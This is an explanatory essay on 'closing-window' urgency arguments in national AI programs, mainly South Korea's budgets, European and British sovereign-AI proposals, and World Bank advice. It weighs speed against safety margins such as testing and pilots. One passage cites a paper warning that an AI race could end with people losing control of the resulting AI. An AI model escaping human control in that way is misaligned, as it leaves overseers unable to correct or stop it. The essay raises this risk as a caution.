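# Closing-Window Arguments in National AI Programs and Their Effect on Safety

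## What a closing-window claim is, and what a safety margin is

Governments and firms that do not build the most advanced AI often argue that they must invest in it quickly or be shut out. This is a closing-window claim, an argument for acting fast because people can obtain some good only by acting before a certain date or event. South Korean President Lee Jae-myung made one on November 4, 2025, when he presented the 2026 budget to the National Assembly. He said that a day's delay put a country a month behind in the industrial era and a year behind in the information era, but that with AI "being a day late means falling a generation behind", according to the English version in Asia Business Daily's *[Full Text] President Lee*. He asked for 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI, more than three times the previous year's 3.3 trillion.

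People disagree about whether closing-window claims are true, whether they make governments move faster, and whether moving faster leads to less testing and weaker safety rules.

### The five elements of the claim

A closing-window claim has five elements, and a listener can check each of them separately. Lee was clear about some and silent about others.

| Element | What Lee told the Assembly | Stated or missing |
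|---|---|---|
| The good at stake | "National survival" and a place among the top three AI powers | Stated, in broad terms |
| The mechanism that shuts the window | Countries that only follow others will be "endlessly left behind" | Mostly missing |
| The date | None | Missing |
| The action urged | Approve 10.1 trillion won for AI | Stated in detail |
| The cost of being late | A generation for each day | Stated, as a figure of speech |

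He was most specific about the action. Of the total, 2.6 trillion won would go to bringing AI into industry, daily life and the public sector, and 7.5 trillion to training people and building infrastructure. The state would buy 15,000 more GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, reaching its target of 35,000 ahead of schedule. It would also support the rapid adoption of AI in 300 everyday products and expand the use of AI in welfare, employment, taxation and the review of new drugs.

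It is much less clear what would close the window. Lee compared the AI program to President Park Chung-hee's highways and to what AP's *South Korean president calls for aggressive AI spending in budget speech* (2025) describes as the internet expansion under President Kim Dae-jung. The comparison is a reason to expect large gains from building, but it doesn't explain why a country that builds two years later would lose them. Possible reasons are that chip makers might sell out their production, a foreign government might restrict exports, early users might gather data that latecomers cannot get, or skilled people might move abroad.

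It matters which of these Lee meant, because each supports a different action. A chip shortage would justify ordering chips, but not putting AI into drug review sooner, since a regulator who waits a year can still use the chips. Lee probably did not mean a shortage, at least for private companies, because he told the Assembly in the same speech that Nvidia had agreed to supply 260,000 GPUs and that Korean firms would have no difficulty getting them.

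Seven months later, his government gave a date for one field. *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026), an article on the presidential office's website, reports that the administration called the next three years a critical window for global leadership in "physical AI", meaning AI that works in robots, vehicles and factories. The administration wants South Korea to be the top country in that field by 2030. Readers can check the claim about the window in mid-2029, although they would still need a way to measure "leadership".

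Lee's warning about being late makes more sense if it means that each day of delay sets a country back further than it did in earlier eras. He plainly did not mean that each day literally loses a generation, since he went on to urge faster work as the means of catching up. A generation is 25 to 30 years, so the literal rate would be roughly 10,000 days lost for each day of delay. Lee also said that Korea had started late because the previous administration wasted time. At the literal rate, no budget could make up for even a few lost months, and his own plan would fail.

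A claim that an opportunity is gradually shrinking is harder to test than a claim that it will end by a deadline. Once a deadline has passed, people can check whether the opportunity ended. A gradual decline has no such date, so people can use the same claim to justify hurry in any year. Lee also left out the late-mover advantage, which is the gain from entering after others have made the early mistakes and prices have fallen. An accurate estimate of the losses from delay would subtract this gain.

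### Who is behind the frontier, and what their programs contain

Frontier models are among the most capable AI models at a given time, and American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them. A non-frontier state or firm does not build such models, so it must buy or borrow them, or catch up.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centered AI, gives a rough picture of where notable AI models come from. It uses a list from the research group Epoch AI, which selects models for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for many citations. The report counts 50 such models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The web version of the chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, counts 59 for the United States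 and 35 for China, presumably because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list. Both counts put these two countries far ahead of everyone else.

Five entries do not make South Korea a frontier state, because a notable model need not be a frontier model. Its government places it in a "third-place group" behind the United States and China and aims for an undisputed third place, according to Asia Business Daily's *Senior Secretary Ha Jungwoo*, a December 2025 interview with a senior aide to Lee. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the term "middle powers" for countries in this position, which cannot compete with the two leaders but still want to influence how the world develops, deploys and governs AI.

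Developing countries are also non-frontier states, and they are writing plans quickly. Stanford HAI reports that more than half of the national AI strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, but cautions that its data cover what governments published, not what they carried out. Firms vary just as widely. LG AI Research in South Korea, which released four notable models in 2025, is trying to catch up, while a hospital chain that rents a chatbot from an American supplier is only buying.

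A national AI program is a government's funded plan to build, buy or deploy AI, together with its rules and institutions. Most programs have four main parts.

Compute, meaning chips and the data centers that house them, usually gets the most press coverage. Stanford HAI counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018, while South Asia had only 2 and the Middle East and North Africa 3. Even the larger efforts are small compared with the leaders'. Chatham House puts the European Union's €20 billion for computing at about 5 per cent of Stargate, the $500 billion American data-center project.

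National AI programs also include domestic models, such as the United Arab Emirates' Falcon series, Singapore's SEA-LION and Chile's Latam-GPT. A state that does not want to train a model from scratch can start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models much better for middle powers than relying on closed ones, but still a form of dependence.

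Deployment in public services is the part that affects citizens most directly. Lee lists welfare, employment, taxation and drug review as examples. How a ministry buys a system affects how quickly it can deploy it. The ministry can hold an open competition or make a direct award, which is a public contract given to one supplier without competition. A direct award normally takes less time.

Finally, there are rules, such as South Korea's basic AI law, which combines support for the industry with safeguards meant to earn public trust. The country's program for 2026 to 2028, the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), has twelve fields, including computing infrastructure, models, talent, public-sector AI, defense and "regulatory innovation". None of the twelve headings mentions testing or safety, though the text under them may. The committee held about a hundred meetings in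 three months to produce the draft.

Many of these programs are described as sovereign AI, meaning models, chips or data centers that a state controls or can rely on without another state's permission. Brookings (2026) finds that sovereignty over the whole chain, from minerals and energy to models and applications, is out of reach for almost every country, and warns of public investment that duplicates other work or ends up stranded. If a closing-window claim is about full independence, then most countries never had a window to miss. There may well be a window for a narrower goal, such as a secure supply of chips for hospitals.

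### What a safety margin is

In engineering, a safety margin is capacity beyond the expected load. Suppose the designers of a bridge expect at most 200 tonnes of traffic and build it to carry 500. The factor of safety is 500/200 = 2.5, and the margin is the spare 300 tonnes. The designers include it because they may have misjudged the traffic, the steel may have hidden flaws, and bridges wear out. It is tempting to leave out the extra steel because the bridge then opens sooner and costs less, and nobody notices the difference until an unusually heavy load crosses.

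In an AI program, the safety margin is the testing, time, staff, legal duties and power to stop that stand between a system and harm, beyond the least needed to launch it. Nobody can state the load on a welfare chatbot in tonnes, so there is no single ratio to calculate. An outsider can still observe several things:

- How many months of evaluation come before the launch. Evaluation is structured testing of an AI system for performance, faults and dangerous behavior, and it can continue after release. Months are a crude measure, since a good team may find more in six weeks than a poor one in a year.
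- Whether there is a real pilot, a limited trial whose results can still change or cancel the full launch. If the ministry has already signed the national contract when the trial begins, the trial is closer to a demonstration.
- Whether the testers are independent, so that neither their pay nor their careers depend on the launch going ahead.
- What share of the budget goes to testing and oversight. The share can fall while the sum rises, if the rest of the program grows faster.
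- When legal duties start. In the European Union, the AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for providers of general-purpose models in August 2025. A grace period, a time after a law takes effect during which the authorities suspend penalties or inspections, pushes the real start back further.
- Who has the power to withdraw the system, and whether the service can run without it. An official who may switch off a benefits system but has no staff left to process claims by hand has little power in practice.

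Lee's speech provides almost no evidence on the budget measure. He named no sum for testing AI systems, and the safety spending he announced was for other purposes: 2,000 more labor inspectors, and 5.5 trillion won for disaster prevention and response. But a speech can mention only a few items in a 728 trillion won budget, so there may be money for AI testing that he didn't mention.

A program can move faster without thinning its safety margin. For example, it can save a year by shortening the queue for building permits and still run every test. The effect of some other measures depends on their details. The June 2026 plan that Theresia describes includes expedited permits and "unprecedented regulatory sandboxes". A sandbox lets firms try out products under relaxed rules, usually with a regulator's supervision. It thins the margin if it waives tests that would otherwise take place, and adds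 to the margin if it provides a trial that a product would not otherwise have had.

### Three separate questions

Whether a closing-window claim was true, whether it caused a program to move fast, and whether that speed reduced safety are separate questions. The answer to any one of them can be yes while the answers to the others are no, though people often argue as if one answer settled all three.

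Imagine a tax ministry that plans to buy a chatbot. The supplier warns that its half-price offer ends on June 30.

In one version of the story, the price does double on July 1. The ministry signs in May, a date it had fixed a year earlier, before anyone mentioned a discount. It also runs every test it had planned, so the claim was true but changed neither the signing date nor the testing.

In another version, the supplier quietly extends the offer through the autumn, so the claim is false. The minister believes it and moves the signing from October to June. The ministry hires more testers and completes all the tests before launch. The claim speeds up the program without making it less safe.

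Suppose again that the offer can be extended. The minister ignores the supplier's false claim but wants the chatbot running before an election, so the ministry drops a four-month pilot to make the date. The rush reduces safety, but the supplier's claim did not cause it.

In real programs, such as the AI textbooks that South Korea rushed into schools in 2025, the claim's effect is harder to isolate because nobody can rerun the program without the claim. The order of events helps a little. MLex's *South Korea's Lee calls for swift passing of 'budget bill'* (2025) notes that Lee's budget speech left unchanged a bill that the government had unveiled in August. Lee had already promised 100 trillion won for AI policy during his election campaign, according to Jang's review of the government's AI policy, *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책*. The speech's sentence about a day and a generation therefore cannot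 have set the size of the plan.

Lee's claim that time was short may have helped the plan through parliament, but the evidence for that is thin too. Most opposition lawmakers boycotted the speech, and Lee's own camp led the legislature. Bloomberg's *South Korea parliament clears 2026 budget to power AI-led growth* (2025) reported that on December 2 parliament approved 727.9 trillion won of the 728 trillion he had asked for. The belief that time was short could still have shaped the plan from the beginning, long before Lee voiced it. Finding out would require knowing what his advisers were telling him before August.

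In his next budget speech, on November 2, 2026, Lee proposed 21.3 trillion won for AI and three "megaprojects" in semiconductors, physical AI and data centers. AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment in record budget* (2026) reports this as nearly twice the current year's amount. It is more than twice the old total of 10.1 trillion won, so the new total must cover a somewhat wider set of projects.

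People take three positions on such programs. Some say countries should hurry because the window is real, and the World Bank made this case for developing countries in 2026. Others distrust claims of urgency because they benefit the people who make them, such as chip sellers and politicians seeking votes. A third group would move fast on purchases and construction but keep the tests and the power to cancel.

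## The case for hurrying

The case for hurrying rests on the old idea in development economics that a country can enter a technology cheaply while it is new, and that entry gets more expensive as the technology matures. Those who now apply it to AI include the World Bank, the Brookings Institution, a group of European AI specialists and executives from technology companies in Britain. They fear different losses, so they want countries to hurry to do different things.

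### Why entry can be cheapest at the start

The economists Carlota Perez and Luc Soete published a classic version of the idea in a 1988 chapter. They asked what a firm must pay to adopt a new technology even when the technology is free. *Presentación* (Yoguel, 2015), which introduced the chapter when a Brazilian journal republished it, lists five costs. The firm has to buy plant and equipment, acquire the relevant science and gain practical experience. If it is first, it also pays for trial and error, which imitators avoid. Finally, it has to make up for whatever its surroundings lack, such as trained workers or an experienced local government.

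Perez and Soete divided the life of a technology into four phases. The minimum that a newcomer needs changes from phase to phase:

| What a newcomer needs | Introduction | Early growth | Late growth | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in plant and equipment | Lowest | Rising | Rising | Highest |
| Skills and experience | Low | Rising | Highest | Falling |
| Scientific and technical knowledge | Highest | Falling | Falling | Lowest |
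| Advantages of location | Highest | Falling | Falling | Lowest |

The window is open during a technology's introduction phase, when equipment costs little, nobody has much experience, and much of the knowledge is still publicly available in universities. A country with good universities and little money can enter then, and may not be able to afford to later. But a country with few scientists faces its highest barrier in the same phase. In Perez and Soete's model, the cost of entry approaches infinity for a firm with almost no relevant knowledge. Such a country would gain more from hurrying to train people than to buy machines.

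Frontier models are well past the phase when they were cheap to build. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the expected capital spending of five American companies at more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI. If Perez and Soete are right, almost every country has missed the chance to build such models cheaply, and a closing-window claim is more plausible for newer uses of AI, such as robots. Even there, their work gives reason for caution, because they held that experience with one product carries over to later products in the same family. If what a company learns from chatbots helps it build robots, today's leaders have a head start in robots too.

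### How latecomers overtake leaders

*Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership* (Lee and Malerba, 2017) examines six industries, including steel, memory chips and wine, and describes three kinds of window in which latecomers can overtake the leaders.

A technological window opens when an invention makes the leaders' experience less valuable. Korean electronics firms overtook Japanese ones when the industry moved from analog to digital. Motorola kept investing in analog phones while Nokia took the market with digital ones. A demand window opens when the leaders neglect new customers, as in China's fast-growing home market. It also opens when a slump bankrupts weak firms and makes entry cheaper. A policy window opens when a government changes the terms of competition through research programs, subsidies, or rules that disadvantage foreign firms.

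Leaders often fail to react because of what economists call the incumbent trap. The leader benefits more from the old technology than anyone else does, and the new one is at first more expensive and less reliable. Keeping the old technology can therefore be a sensible decision at the time, even if it looks foolish later.

Latecomers can also fail to react when a window opens. The successful ones already had capable firms, good universities, suppliers and finance. Ireland's software industry began to catch up with America's but never took the lead, which Lee and Malerba call an aborted catch-up. *A history-friendly model of the successive changes in industrial leadership* (Landini, Lee and Malerba, 2017) also found aborted catch-ups in simulations, depending on factors such as how disruptive the new technology was and how locked in the firms were. This is a good argument for starting early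 even when nobody knows when the next window will open, since a country cannot build universities and suppliers after it does.

This framework is a weaker argument for treating AI as a last chance, because windows of opportunity recur in it. Nokia, for example, took the lead from Motorola and then lost it to Samsung and Apple. Slumps also favor newcomers, while booms favor leaders, so a government that buys chips at the height of a boom may be paying the highest price.

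### How lock-in raises the price of waiting

A technology has increasing returns when each new user makes it more attractive to the next one. The economist Brian Arthur wrote in the same 1988 book that this can lead to lock-in, in which an early lead decides which technology wins, even if a rival is better.

Suppose hospitals choose, one after another, between a foreign AI system and a domestic one. Each hospital values the foreign system at 10 points and the domestic one at 12. Either system is worth another 0.1 points to a hospital for each other hospital that uses it, because the hospitals can share data, trained staff and solutions to problems. The foreign system launches first.

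1. When 10 hospitals use the foreign system, it is worth 11 points to the next one. A domestic system that launched now would win, at 12.
2. When 20 hospitals use it, the two systems are level.
3. When 30 hospitals use it, it is worth 13 points. The next hospital picks it too, which makes it still more attractive to the one after, although every hospital would be better off if all of them used the domestic system.

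The window doesn't shut completely at 20 hospitals, since the state can still pay others to choose the domestic system. If 30 hospitals are on the foreign system, the state has to pay the first hospital that chooses the domestic one 1 point, the second 0.9 and so on, for a total of 5.5 points. If it waits until 50 are on the foreign system, the total is 46.5 points, more than eight times as much, assuming that enough hospitals have yet to choose.

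Brookings expects something similar as foreign AI moves from offices into factories and infrastructure. It predicts that data will pile up inside proprietary systems, workers will learn skills that fit only one platform, and governments will hesitate to disrupt services people depend on.

Lock-in is a reason to hurry with an alternative or to make switching easier, but not to sign a contract with a foreign supplier sooner, since that would start the lock-in earlier. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends buying AI from several countries and ensuring that the parts work together, so that a government can replace one supplier without rebuilding everything. It gives India's and Brazil's instant-payment networks, UPI and Pix, as models. A country that managed this would have more time to decide.

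### Cheap access and computing power

Developing countries can now adapt models that others spent billions to train. The World Bank fears this may not last. One of its charts, titled "A closing window", shows that the share of newly released notable models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. If developers stopped releasing model parameters, countries that started later would have to rent access to models instead of downloading them.

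This is one of the easier closing-window claims to test, but a falling share is weak evidence on its own. The number of open models can rise while their share falls, and a country needs only a few good ones. Brookings notes that Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier cost very little to obtain. Nobody can take back a copy that a ministry has downloaded, though it will gradually become outdated.

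A country that rents AI models from abroad can lose access suddenly. After the United States briefly cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* argued for domestic capacity on the grounds that "if you rent your AI from abroad, someone else holds the off switch". A government can restrict exports in any year, so this danger justifies arranging a fallback soon, but not racing to meet a particular deadline.

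Europe 2031, a scenario by eight authors published on June 11, 2026, treats computing power as Europe's most urgent need. In the story, Europe holds 5% of the world's AI compute against America's 80% and has little to bargain with. The United States begins to ration frontier AI by country in 2029 and puts most of Europe in the second tier. Because the story is fiction, it shows how Europe could lose access but is no evidence that it will.

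Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) estimates that global AI capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. On current plans, Europe's share rises to 8% in 2028 and then falls back to slightly above 5%. The forecast recommends 15%. Large data centers take years to build, so even if Europe had decided on that target in 2026, most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 or 2031. Chip makers are already producing close to their maximum, so Europe would mostly be taking chips that would otherwise go to the United States. Some old industrial areas in countries such as Germany and Poland already have grid connections big enough for a large data center, but each can go to only one project.

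The expected slowdown in growth makes waiting look worse still. The forecast puts growth in AI compute at around 2.2 times a year now, slowing to 1.25 times by 2031. A region that has 5% of the total and wants 15% a year later would need about 23% of the new capacity at today's rate. At the 2031 rate it would need 55%, because there would be much less new capacity relative to the old. This calculation ignores the retirement of old chips, which would give latecomers another chance to gain share.

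Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, objects that the plan would deepen the dependence it is meant to reduce, since Europe would fill the new data centers with American chips and American models. *Europe 2031* calls for terms that keep the infrastructure under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to frontier AI. Caudron replies that no such guarantee is possible, because American law applies to American systems abroad. Washington would probably find it harder to disable a data center in France than to block a model that runs in Virginia, but Europe would still need American replacements when the chips wore out. Caudron still wants Europe to work "against the clock", but on putting AI to good use.

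### Domestic industry and bargaining power

Brookings sees industry's most promising opening in AI for factories, machines and infrastructure. American platforms are less entrenched there than in offices, and Europe, Japan and South Korea have engineers, manufacturers and data from production lines. China is a formidable competitor, with 54% of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024. Brookings therefore advises Europe, Japan and South Korea to concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers may care more about who controls the technology than about its price.

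These projects are slow. Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors, plans a general model for around fiscal year 2028 and a model for robots around 2030. The European Union announced its program of very large data centers, called AI "gigafactories", in February 2025 but opened the tender only on July 30, 2026. The first ones are unlikely to operate before mid-2028. The British government launched a plan in June 2026 for a £750 million supercomputer that will start operating in 2030.

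Long lead times make delay dangerous because the time to decide runs out well before the market closes. If foreign systems will be too costly to remove from European factories by 2031, and a European alternative takes four years to build, the last safe date to start is 2027, when the market will still look wide open. The weak point of the argument is the lock-in date, 2031 in this example. Brookings gives lead times but no date for when lock-in becomes irreversible, and without that date nobody can calculate the deadline. It says only that the window will not stay open indefinitely, and it rejects the idea that success must come within months.

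British executives made a similar argument in an open letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in September 2026. Koopman (2026), in *'Resilience or reliance'*, reports that the AI company Cosine coordinated the letter and that the signatories included senior figures from BT, Telefónica Tech, Leonardo, HPE, Kainos and Sopra Steria. They asked for at least £20 billion over five years, 40 times the government's existing £500 million Sovereign AI fund. According to Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, the money would come through public investment, purchase guarantees and co-investment, and would pay for computing power, electricity, data centers and networks for government, defense, universities and strategic industries. The signatories also asked for a fast-track procurement route.

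The executives argue that countries with reliable computing power, models and procurement will have more resilience and influence, and that countries without them "risk becoming dependent on decisions, infrastructure and operating conditions determined elsewhere". They want a government plan published within 90 days and a ten-year strategy that all parties support. In the passages that Koopman and Woollacott quote, the executives do not say what would happen if the plan came later. Cosine stands to gain from the spending because it is developing a British model with BT among its partners, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*. This is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

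Europe, Japan and South Korea have bargaining power because they supply machines, materials and memory chips that the American AI industry needs. Governments are also very large customers. Brookings points out that public authorities in the European Union buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, and proposes that middle powers commit part of such spending to shared suppliers. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) suggests that NATO members adopt common cloud standards so that they can pool their demand and avoid depending on one vendor. This window would close gradually, as each government that signs a long contract of its own leaves less demand to pool.

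### Skills and the cost of delay to people

The World Bank is the most prominent advocate of hurrying in developing countries. When it released its report on August 4 (World Bank 2026), the report's director, Gaurav Nayyar, said that "the window to get this right is narrow". The Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said developing countries "must hurry" because AI is spreading faster than electricity or the internet did.

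The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, according to the World Bank. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. These figures alone could just as well reassure a minister, since people got ChatGPT without waiting for a national program. The case for haste depends on electricity, internet access and expertise, which spread more slowly. Nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet. Nayyar writes in the United Nations' *World Bank / World Development Report* that building expertise through education can take generations. A country that waits to build these foundations until it wants to use AI widely will be too late.

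The World Bank's job figures show what is at stake:

| Share of existing jobs | Developing countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation by generative AI | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Meaningfully more productive with AI | 16.2% | 18.7% |

Developing countries thus have 3.6 jobs that AI could improve for each one at risk, while high-income countries have 1.3. In the report's foreword, Gill gives higher figures for jobs open to automation, less than a tenth in developing countries and more than a third in high-income ones, so the levels depend on the definition. Either way, poorer countries have less to fear. But the figures measure the size of the gain, not how long it will be available, and if AI could help a nurse in 2026, it could still help her in 2029.

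She and her patients cannot get back the three years in between. That loss may be the best argument for hurrying, because it occurs even if no window ever closes. Gill writes that AI-generated medical imaging in Bangladesh raised the number of patients screened each day for diabetes-related eye problems by 40 percent. With that increase, a clinic that used to screen 50 people a day would screen 70, or 5,000 more over 250 working days. If the health ministry waits a year, some of those people will lose sight that treatment could have saved. Gill also reports that AI weather forecasts saved small farmers in the Indian state of Telangana up to $560 each, and that a text-message tutoring system in Ghana produced nearly a year's worth of mathematics learning for as little as $5 per student.

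People who want more testing have to account for the harm done by delay. Suppose a screening tool would save the sight of 10 people a month, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it has a fault that would blind 300 people before anyone noticed. A test that is sure to find the fault would save the sight of 30 people on average. It is worth doing if it takes two months, during which 20 people would lose their sight without the tool, but not if it takes four months, during which 40 would.

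The argument works only for tools that help, and nobody knows whether most of them do. In Nigeria, a medical AI trained on data from rich countries recommended more laboratory tests than local conditions warranted. The World Bank finds that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care, and that few AI health tools have been evaluated well enough to justify large-scale use. For tools that haven't been, the cost of delay is a reason to start trials sooner.

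### The warning against building too early

The World Bank itself makes the main objection to hurrying. It recommends that developing countries first adopt existing AI tools, then adapt them to local languages and conditions, and only later build frontier models. Each step takes more money, skill and infrastructure than the one before. The sequence is meant to prevent "costly and inefficient attempts to replicate advanced AI" before a country has the foundations. The World Bank does not consider frontier models a realistic near-term goal for most developing countries.

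The World Bank puts building last, which seems to conflict with Perez and Soete's finding that entry is cheapest at the start. But a poor country gives up little by postponing a frontier model it could not afford anyway. Adaptation is still at the early stage, when entry is cheap. Small models can run offline on ordinary hardware, and few firms anywhere have much experience with, say, farming advice by voice call in a local language. A local team also knows things about the crops and the farmers that a company in California does not. A country can therefore hurry to adapt AI while waiting to build a frontier model.

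Most people who want richer countries to hurry accept a similar limit. Brookings says that cheap Chinese models weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. *Europe 2031* calls it unlikely that Europe can still compete in language models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) argues that the race still open to middle powers is to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies, and warns them against "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives".

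The British letter comes closest to what the World Bank warns against, because it asks for public money for British-led models. Britain already has the electricity, universities and institutions that the World Bank wants poorer countries to build first, and the executives propose models for particular fields such as cyber security, defense and science. But £20 billion over five years is £4 billion a year, less than 1% of the capital spending that Brookings expects from the five American companies in 2026. That could pay for secure computing for hospitals and the armed forces, and for adapting models that others have built, but it could not keep Britain at the frontier.

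## The case that urgency serves sellers and politicians

Talk of an AI race can do harm even if nobody is racing, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They warned that either the talk or an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict between countries more likely. A government that believes a rival is racing may drop tests to keep up, even if that belief is wrong.

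*Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from CNAS, a defense think tank in Washington, made a similar argument about individual countries. More than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives by then, and the essay argued that falling behind was not the real danger for any of them.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how a false story about a race can also come true. One country spends more on AI because it thinks its rival is racing. The rival sees the spending as a threat and spends more too, which gives the first country the evidence it had lacked. Contributors to a 2026 essay collection from Cambridge University's Bennett School, including Sir Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro, share this worry. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that they think the story is powerful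 less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

### Whether speed buys a lasting lead

Arbel and Tokson, who teach law at American universities, think that a lead in AI is worth having but will not last. Competition in AI has no end point like the Moon landing, which ended the race to the Moon. A leader's discoveries also reach its rivals quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before it answers. The company kept its methods secret, but competitors could see that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach successfully.

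Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last for decades. Stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips are hard to copy because they depend on factories, huge investment and unwritten know-how. AI that improves itself could be another exception, since a small lead might keep growing. They doubt this will happen, because returns to research usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks.

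Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take self-improvement more seriously, noting that AI coding agents already play a large part in AI engineering. They still oppose a race, because a rival could win it, it could start a war, and people could lose control of the resulting AI. The case against racing therefore doesn't depend on leads being short.

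Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines how people use the race as an argument against safety rules. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Its supporters make three promises, and Abiri disputes each of them:

- The lead will last. Abiri answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months.
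- Fewer rules will mean faster innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules often help, because companies that don't know what they are liable for hold back.
- The country will be safer. Abiri answers that rivals soon get the same dangerous capabilities, and that no country then has the safeguards to contain them.

The answer about innovation is the weakest because much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules. Emissions standards may have given carmakers a reason to develop electric cars, but a six-month test of a benefits system may only delay the system without encouraging any innovation.

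### What applies to countries that cannot win

Most of this work is about the United States and China. *The Great AI Game*, from the Vienna foreign-policy institute oiip, divides the competition into two races. Unlike Arbel and Tokson, it considers AI a true winner-takes-all contest for the superpowers. Like Brookings, it considers full independence unrealistic for almost every other state, and it concludes that their real choice is how to manage dependence.

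The argument that knowledge leaks applies more strongly to these states than to the superpowers, because they are the ones that receive the leaked knowledge. Suppose a hospital authority had begun a four-month pilot when OpenAI released o1. The pilot would have ended at about the time DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that the authority could have downloaded for free. The authority would have given up four months of use and gained test results and a second supplier. The argument casts much less doubt on closing-window claims about computing power than on those about models, because chips and data centers can't be downloaded.

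The fear of setting off a spiral, in which countries speed up in response to one another, matters less for smaller countries, because neither the United States nor China will speed up if Chile orders a supercomputer. But smaller countries compete with one another for data centers and AI companies, and each could adopt looser rules than the others to attract them.

A state that doesn't build frontier models faces different safety risks. It may skip the pilot of a welfare system, or buy a model whose developer skipped tests to stay ahead, but it will not lose control of a frontier model in its own laboratory. If the leading developers are skipping tests, their customers have more reason to do their own testing.

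Governments may also hurry without knowing what they want. In its introduction to a collection of essays on AI industrial policy, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, notes that governments around the world are trying out tax credits, direct investment and partnerships with companies without a clearly defined vision. A closing-window claim can make up for the missing vision because it seems to give governments a reason to buy before they have decided what the purchase is for.

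### What sellers gain

A ministry in a hurry compares fewer offers, is more willing to make a direct award, and signs before prices fall. All of this helps the supplier, and if the system works badly, the ministry and the public bear much of the loss.

OpenAI's *AI in South Korea* (2025), an "economic blueprint" published twelve days before President Lee's budget speech, is a good example of a supplier's closing-window claim. On the page that introduces it, OpenAI lists "a window of opportunity" among its answers to the question "why now", explaining that frontier AI is advancing rapidly and that global cooperation will shape the next decade of productivity and innovation. OpenAI devotes a section of the blueprint to the window and argues there that industry, hospitals and schools urgently need AI, but OpenAI doesn't say when the window will close or what will close it.

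OpenAI is more specific about what South Korea should do. It advises the country to develop its own models while also adopting frontier AI through partnerships with the companies that build it, and OpenAI is one of the few companies that could be the partner. It considers existing frontier systems the most viable option for small firms and rural areas, and it wants local governments to sign agreements with frontier providers for use in education.

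To argue that time is short, OpenAI cites a PwC projection that the winners of the AI competition will emerge within a few years and could stay ahead for decades. It also cites a KPMG survey in which 67% of corporate leaders expected AI to change their business fundamentally within two years. PwC and KPMG sell advice on adopting AI, so they too gain if their readers hurry to adopt it.

Some of the blueprint's numbers are inconsistent. OpenAI expects the world market for AI in smart factories to grow from $154.9 billion to $726.4 billion by 2030, and gives the growth rate as 15% a year in one place and 10% in another. Five years of growth at 15% would bring the market to only about $312 billion. Reaching $726.4 billion would take about 36% a year. This is probably carelessness, but anyone who used the $726.4 billion figure to argue for haste would be relying on a forecast that doesn't match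 the growth rates in the same document.

OpenAI also recommends measures that would add to South Korea's safety margin, including standardized testing, gradual launches that the operator can reverse, real-time monitoring, and an independent committee to certify AI tools for classrooms. It wants partnerships to begin in a few fields and expand later. The blueprint also cannot have determined the size of Lee's AI budget, because the government had already unveiled it in August.

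There is more evidence about how companies have used the argument in the United States. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, retells a New Yorker report about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash program to build AI with general human abilities, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

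Military suppliers made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. This is evidence that the people who warned of a race were also selling to the government they warned, but it doesn't establish that the warnings led to the contracts, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI.

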